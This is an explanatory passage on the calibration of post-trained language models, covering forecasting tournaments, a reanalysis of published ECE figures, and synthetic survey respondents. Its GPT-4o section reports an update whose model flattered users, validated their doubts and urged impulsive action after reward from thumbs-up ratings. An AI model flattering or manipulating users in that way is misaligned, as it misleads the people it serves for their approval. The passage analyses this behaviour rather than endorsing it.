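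The ECE figure for GPT-5.2 is probably much too high. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes." GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If its answers had matched its numbers, it would have said "yes" almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time. It must often have answered "no" with a high number, which was probably its confidence in "no." The ECE calculation treats such an answer as a confident "yes." The DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models show the same mismatch, while Claude shows little of it.

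Nel also gives each model's average confidence, counting a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence. Comparing this with accuracy avoids most of the problem:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) | Published ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 28.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 29.8 |
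| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 39.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 29.7 |

All five models are still overconfident. The differences can understate the calibration error because opposite errors cancel, but they give little support to the claim about reasoning. That claim also rests on comparing different models rather than one model with and without extended reasoning.

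Alur and colleagues found the opposite error. Their system searches for news and combines ten forecasts, and the combined forecasts were too close to 50%. They multiplied the log odds by $\sqrt{3}$, which changes 60% to 67% and 80% to 92%. This improved the Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Multiplying by $\sqrt{3}$ is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.58, whereas the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues tested on exam questions needed a temperature of 2.5.

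In one case, the question was whether a swimming record would still stand a month later. The model estimated about a 0.13% chance per week that such a record would be broken, which implies a 99.4% chance that it would last the month. It then mentioned the approaching Paris competition and a possible error on Wikipedia, and answered 97%. These real risks may partly justify the lower number, but the model also wrote that it had lowered the number as a hedge.

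Alur and colleagues think this caution probably comes from RLHF, but they don't compare their models with base models. Their own results suggest it could also come from combining forecasts, which can cause underconfidence by itself. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be 84% sure. Human superforecasters' combined forecasts also improved when made more extreme, and the best multiplier for them was 1.72, almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$. The best multiplier for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so RLHF or the prompt could still account for some of its caution.

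Post-trained models can therefore look overconfident in one setting and underconfident in another. The two tests differ in their questions, search tools and number of forecasts per question, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Many bot developers correct forecasts outside the model. Rescaling improved the Brier score of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, and 38% of the prize winners in late 2025 capped their bots' most extreme forecasts.

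### What accurate forecasts rule out

The tournament results are strong evidence that preference fine-tuning doesn't cause a general loss of world-modeling. A system built on post-trained models would be unlikely to match professional forecasters if those models no longer represented how the world works. Search supplies recent facts, but the models still have to infer what those facts imply.

This is compatible with the higher surprisal of post-trained models on human-written text, because forecasting whether a company will go public doesn't require predicting the wording of the news story about it. The bots also write out their probabilities, so the results don't depend on whether their token probabilities are good forecasts.

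A smaller loss is still possible, because a base model with the same tools and a suitable prompt might forecast even better. The published comparisons also don't test for optimism, because they group questions by subject or format, but not by whether people would welcome the outcome. Researchers could add that label to the existing questions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

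The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

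Users usually give a thumbs-up right after the reply, before they can find out whether the advice was good. Like the bonus for a reassuring diagnosis in the earlier example, rewarding a thumbs-up could change a model's answer without changing its estimate of the odds.

OpenAI's account doesn't show whether the model's estimates changed, because it includes no measurements of the model's probabilities or factual forecasts before and after the update. Before restoring the old version, OpenAI reduced the problem by giving the model new instructions, which suggests that the model could still give franker replies. Since the two versions were closely related, this case is better evidence about training than a comparison between different companies' models. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used fresh data and users' saved information, so the ratings may not have been the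 only cause.

### Chat models as survey respondents

Some researchers use chat models in place of people in surveys, which is cheaper and faster. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They had ChatGPT answer as people with particular ages, incomes, political views and other characteristics, and rate how warmly they felt toward social and political groups. They then compared these ratings with those of respondents to the American National Election Studies.

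The ratings averaged close to the real ones but varied less. The relationships between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed significantly from those in the real data. Small changes in the prompt's wording altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later.

Simulated ratings that vary too little can mislead a researcher even if their average is right. Suppose real ratings have a standard deviation of 24 points and simulated ones have 12. The number of respondents needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who planned a survey from the simulated ratings would recruit only a quarter of the people needed. A researcher who used the simulated ratings in place of a survey would report a margin of error half as wide as it should be.

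Preference fine-tuning may have reduced the variety, as it seems to have done for the Llama 2 chat model on opinion surveys, but the prompt could also have reduced it. Two people of the same age, income and party can feel very differently about a group, while a model that knows only these facts may give the typical answer for both people. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give the same descriptions to a matched base model. They can't do this with ChatGPT, and the changes over three months show that even the post-trained model may not stay the same long enough to repeat a study.
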